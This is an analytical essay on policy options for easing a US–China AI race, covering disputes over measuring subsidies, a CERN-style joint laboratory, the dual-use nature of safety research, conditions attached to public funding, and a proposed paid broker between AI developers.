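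Investment funds are even harder to police. The finance ministry supplied only 36% of the money for the first phase of China's Big Fund, but state-related bodies as a whole, including the ministry and the tobacco monopoly, supplied nearly 98%. China had more than 1,800 government investment funds by 2021, and local ones do not have to publish accounts. Even with full accounts, an inspector would have to judge whether a private investor would have bought the same shares at the same price.

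The OECD's database of industrial subsidies uses companies' accounts where government reports are missing, but it doesn't yet include shares that governments buy on generous terms. This is a serious gap for chips, because a 2019 OECD study of 21 large chip companies found that Chinese firms had received 86% of such support (TechNode, 2019). Company accounts are also becoming less useful. The OECD reports that many Chinese firms that used to list each grant now publish only a total.

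The two governments do not agree on what a subsidy is. China argues that its state-owned companies are not "public bodies" under WTO rules, so the cheap loans and materials they supply don't count as subsidies. In June 2026 its commerce ministry also rejected the OECD's definition, the South China Morning Post reported. Bown points out that limiting exports of a material can help domestic manufacturers as a subsidy would, by making the material cheaper at home. By that logic, American chip export controls may also subsidise American AI developers.

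Military budgets raised the same problem. In 1973 the UN General Assembly backed a Soviet proposal that the five permanent members of the Security Council cut their military spending by 10%. Nothing came of it, partly because nobody could reliably compare Soviet budgets with Western ones. The US-Soviet agreement of 1972 had limited missile launchers, which satellites could count. The equivalent for AI would be to limit large data centres or advanced chips, including privately funded ones. That would go much further than anything the US and China have accepted in their talks.

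### A CERN for AI

Governments could also fund AI research jointly, as European countries do for particle physics at CERN. Twelve states founded CERN in 1954, and its members share the cost roughly in proportion to national income. Its founding treaty rules out military work and requires it to publish its results. A similar organization for AI could give researchers from every member country access to the same computers and findings, so that no member would gain a lead from them.

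CERN costs about $1.5 billion a year. At $2 an hour per chip, that would rent about 85,000 AI chips, roughly the capacity of Huawei's Horinger site and less than a tenth of Colossus 2's. This would be plenty for safety research, but a laboratory meant to replace national efforts at the frontier would need many times more. It would also need members to share work that is very valuable to their own companies, which particle physicists rarely have to do.

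ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, shows that rivals can build something expensive together. It grew out of a 1985 summit between Reagan and Gorbachev, and its members include the United States, China and Russia. Members build many of the parts at home and share the knowledge. But ITER was originally due to start up around 2016 and is now scheduled to begin research in 2034. A similar delay in a joint AI project would be welcome if the project had replaced a race, but members would more likely keep their own programmes, as they have in fusion.

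Admitting China would therefore do the most to reduce rivalry, but it would also be the hardest option to agree on, because American export controls are meant to keep China from using the kind of computers the laboratory would need. A laboratory shared only among allies would be easier to set up, but Beijing could reasonably see it as a rival bloc. China would also have more reason to respond if the allies eliminated more of their duplicated work.

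In Armstrong and colleagues' model, halving the enmity between two teams reduces the risk more than cutting the number of teams from three to two. So a merger among allies could easily do more harm than good if it made China more hostile.

Excluding a rival from a joint project can remove a chance to avoid duplication, as happened with the International Space Station. American law kept NASA from working with China, and China built its own station. The exclusion did not cause the duplication, because China had approved its programme in 1992, long before the law.

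The comparison with CERN can also make an ordinary competitive programme look cooperative. Ursula von der Leyen, the European Commission's president, invoked CERN when she announced the EU's €20 billion plan for AI data centres, although one of their main purposes is to help European companies catch up. A more modest laboratory that worked only on safety and published everything would give outsiders less to fear. But governments have struggled to include China even in safety work. The international network of AI safety institutes began in November 2024 without China.

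### Spending that a rival has less reason to fear

A government can act alone by putting more of its money into safety research, computers for public-interest work and defences against misuse. In Jervis's terms, this spending would be defensive rather than offensive. From 1991, the United States even spent billions of dollars helping its former enemy secure and dismantle Soviet nuclear weapons, because stolen warheads would have endangered both countries.

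Funding safety research reassures a rival only if the rival can tell it from spending on capability, and often the rival can't. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgements, partly to make them safer. OpenAI later used the method to make language models follow instructions. In 2022 its testers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of a 175-billion-parameter model that wasn't. The method then helped make ChatGPT a success.

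Kapelko proposes to screen grants with a measure that Ren and colleagues developed in 2024. Ren and colleagues combined each model's results on a range of general tests into one ability score. If a safety test ranks models in nearly the same order as that score, it mostly measures general ability, and work that improves the test result may just make models more capable. This is a sensible check on tests, but it is harder to apply to a research proposal. Kapelko concedes that there is no agreed way to apply it to interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, because the same findings can help people both detect and design attacks on a model.

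A safety grant can also help a company build more powerful AI even if the research it funds does not. Suppose a company plans to spend $100 million on safety and the government gives it a $60 million safety grant. If the company cuts its own safety budget to $40 million and spends the $60 million it saved on chips, total safety spending is still $100 million, and the grant has in effect paid for chips. Universities and independent institutes are safer recipients because they have no frontier model to spend the savings on.

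Limiting a public computer's size reassures a rival more than stating its purpose does. A government can reassign a machine meant for medical research overnight, but a machine with 5,000 chips would need about five and a half years for a training run that takes 100,000 chips 100 days. A government that wants to reassure a rival should build several small systems that are hard to combine for a single training run.

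Defences differ in how much they threaten a rival. Better ventilation against airborne disease threatens nobody, and neither does a published repair to software that both countries use. From 2023 to 2025, DARPA ran a contest for AI systems that find and repair flaws in widely used software, and the finalists released their systems publicly. This strengthened defenders everywhere, but an attacker could use the same systems to find flaws.

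Successful safety research could also encourage a race. In the earlier race-or-pause game, both states pause if racing carries a 45% chance of catastrophe, and each gets a payoff of 40. If research cuts that chance to 20%, both race, and each has an expected payoff of 0. They would do better than when they paused only if the chance fell below 4%. These numbers are invented, and real governments are not pausing now, so safer AI would probably still be an improvement. But safety research might do more good if governments also agreed on how to use it.

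### Conditions on grants and shares

Companies will accept expensive conditions in return for public money, as they did with the CHIPS Act's limits on expanding in China. A government could require AI developers that take its money to allow outside safety tests, report accidents or slow down if the rival country's developers do.

A government could also attach its conditions to a share in the company it funds. In June 2025 the US government received a "golden share" in U.S. Steel that lets it veto decisions such as moving production abroad. A Chinese state fund bought 1% of a ByteDance subsidiary in 2021 and got a seat on its board. Either government could in principle use such a share to stop a dangerous training run.

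Public money gives governments little leverage over frontier developers at present. The Pentagon's contract with Anthropic, for example, is tiny compared with the company's revenue, so Anthropic could turn it down. Sales-tax exemptions for data centres are worth more, and a state could make them conditional on meeting safety duties. A developer might then build in another state, unless Congress set the same terms in every state.

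Officials may also drop conditions or use them for the opposite purpose. The US government gave up its right to reclaim Intel's first grant payments when it took shares in the company. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to lift its limits on using its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and threatened to cut the company off when it refused. A government that wanted to speed up AI development could find a golden share just as useful.

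A promise to slow down if the rival does is attractive because the government making it can keep racing until the rival slows. In September 1991 President George H. W. Bush announced deep cuts in short-range nuclear weapons and invited the Soviet Union to do the same. Gorbachev did so eight days later, without a treaty. The European Union had less success when it offered to cut its emissions by 30% instead of 20% by 2020 if other countries made comparable efforts, and it never decided that they had.

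A promise about AI could fail in the same way, because each government would have to decide whether the other's companies had slowed down. If DeepSeek released nothing for six months, it might have paused, lacked chips or kept a better model secret. The condition would need to be something observable, such as a limit on the size of training runs, and inspectors would need a way to check it. Otherwise each government could wait indefinitely for the other to act.

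### A paid broker between developers

Kapelko's 2026 proposal relies on private developers instead of governments. A broker would find pairs of developers that could gain from sharing computing power, data or some research findings, handle the contracts and checks, and spend its fee from each deal on safety research. Joining would be voluntary. Developers would join because the fee would be lower than the cost of arranging a deal themselves, and they would not bypass the broker later because it could exclude them from future deals.

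Cooperation of this kind would speed up AI, so the fee has to fund enough safety research to offset the extra danger. The research is meant to end the situation in which developers race despite an expected loss. In the earlier example, that would require raising the chance of a safe release from 80% to about 97%. Partial precedents include industry bodies that finance and police themselves, and patent pools, in which companies share inventions on agreed terms.

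Kapelko proves that the scheme fails if too much of the safety money ends up advancing capability. Beyond a certain share, a larger fund cannot help, because it speeds up the developers more than it speeds up the safety work.

The fee may also be too high for anyone to pay. Dividing Kapelko's fee by the gain from a deal gives:

*fee ÷ gain = (2 × rate of safety learning × chance of disaster ÷ growth rate) × (damage ÷ combined value of the two companies)*

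Suppose two years of safety work leaves a 20% chance of disaster (a learning rate of about 0.8 a year) and the companies' value grows by 30% a year. For two companies worth $1 trillion each, the fee then exceeds the whole gain if a disaster would do more than about $1.9 trillion of damage. The Covid-19 pandemic cost the world economy several times that. Kapelko expects developers to join by a comfortable margin, but this would be true only if the potential disaster were fairly small or the broker charged much less than the danger justified.

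Kapelko admits that national AI programmes in the United States and China could bypass a voluntary broker, but considers this less serious than it looks. Export controls and political hostility already prevent the two governments from cooperating, so neither would be avoiding the fee while keeping the gains from cooperation. But a state programme could still accelerate without paying towards safety, and government funding could lead private developers to ignore the broker too.

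The same export controls would probably confine the broker to deals within each country or alliance. American developers would then pool their computing power and findings with each other but not with Chinese developers. That could look to Beijing much like the national AI project that some of Washington's advisers have been asking for.
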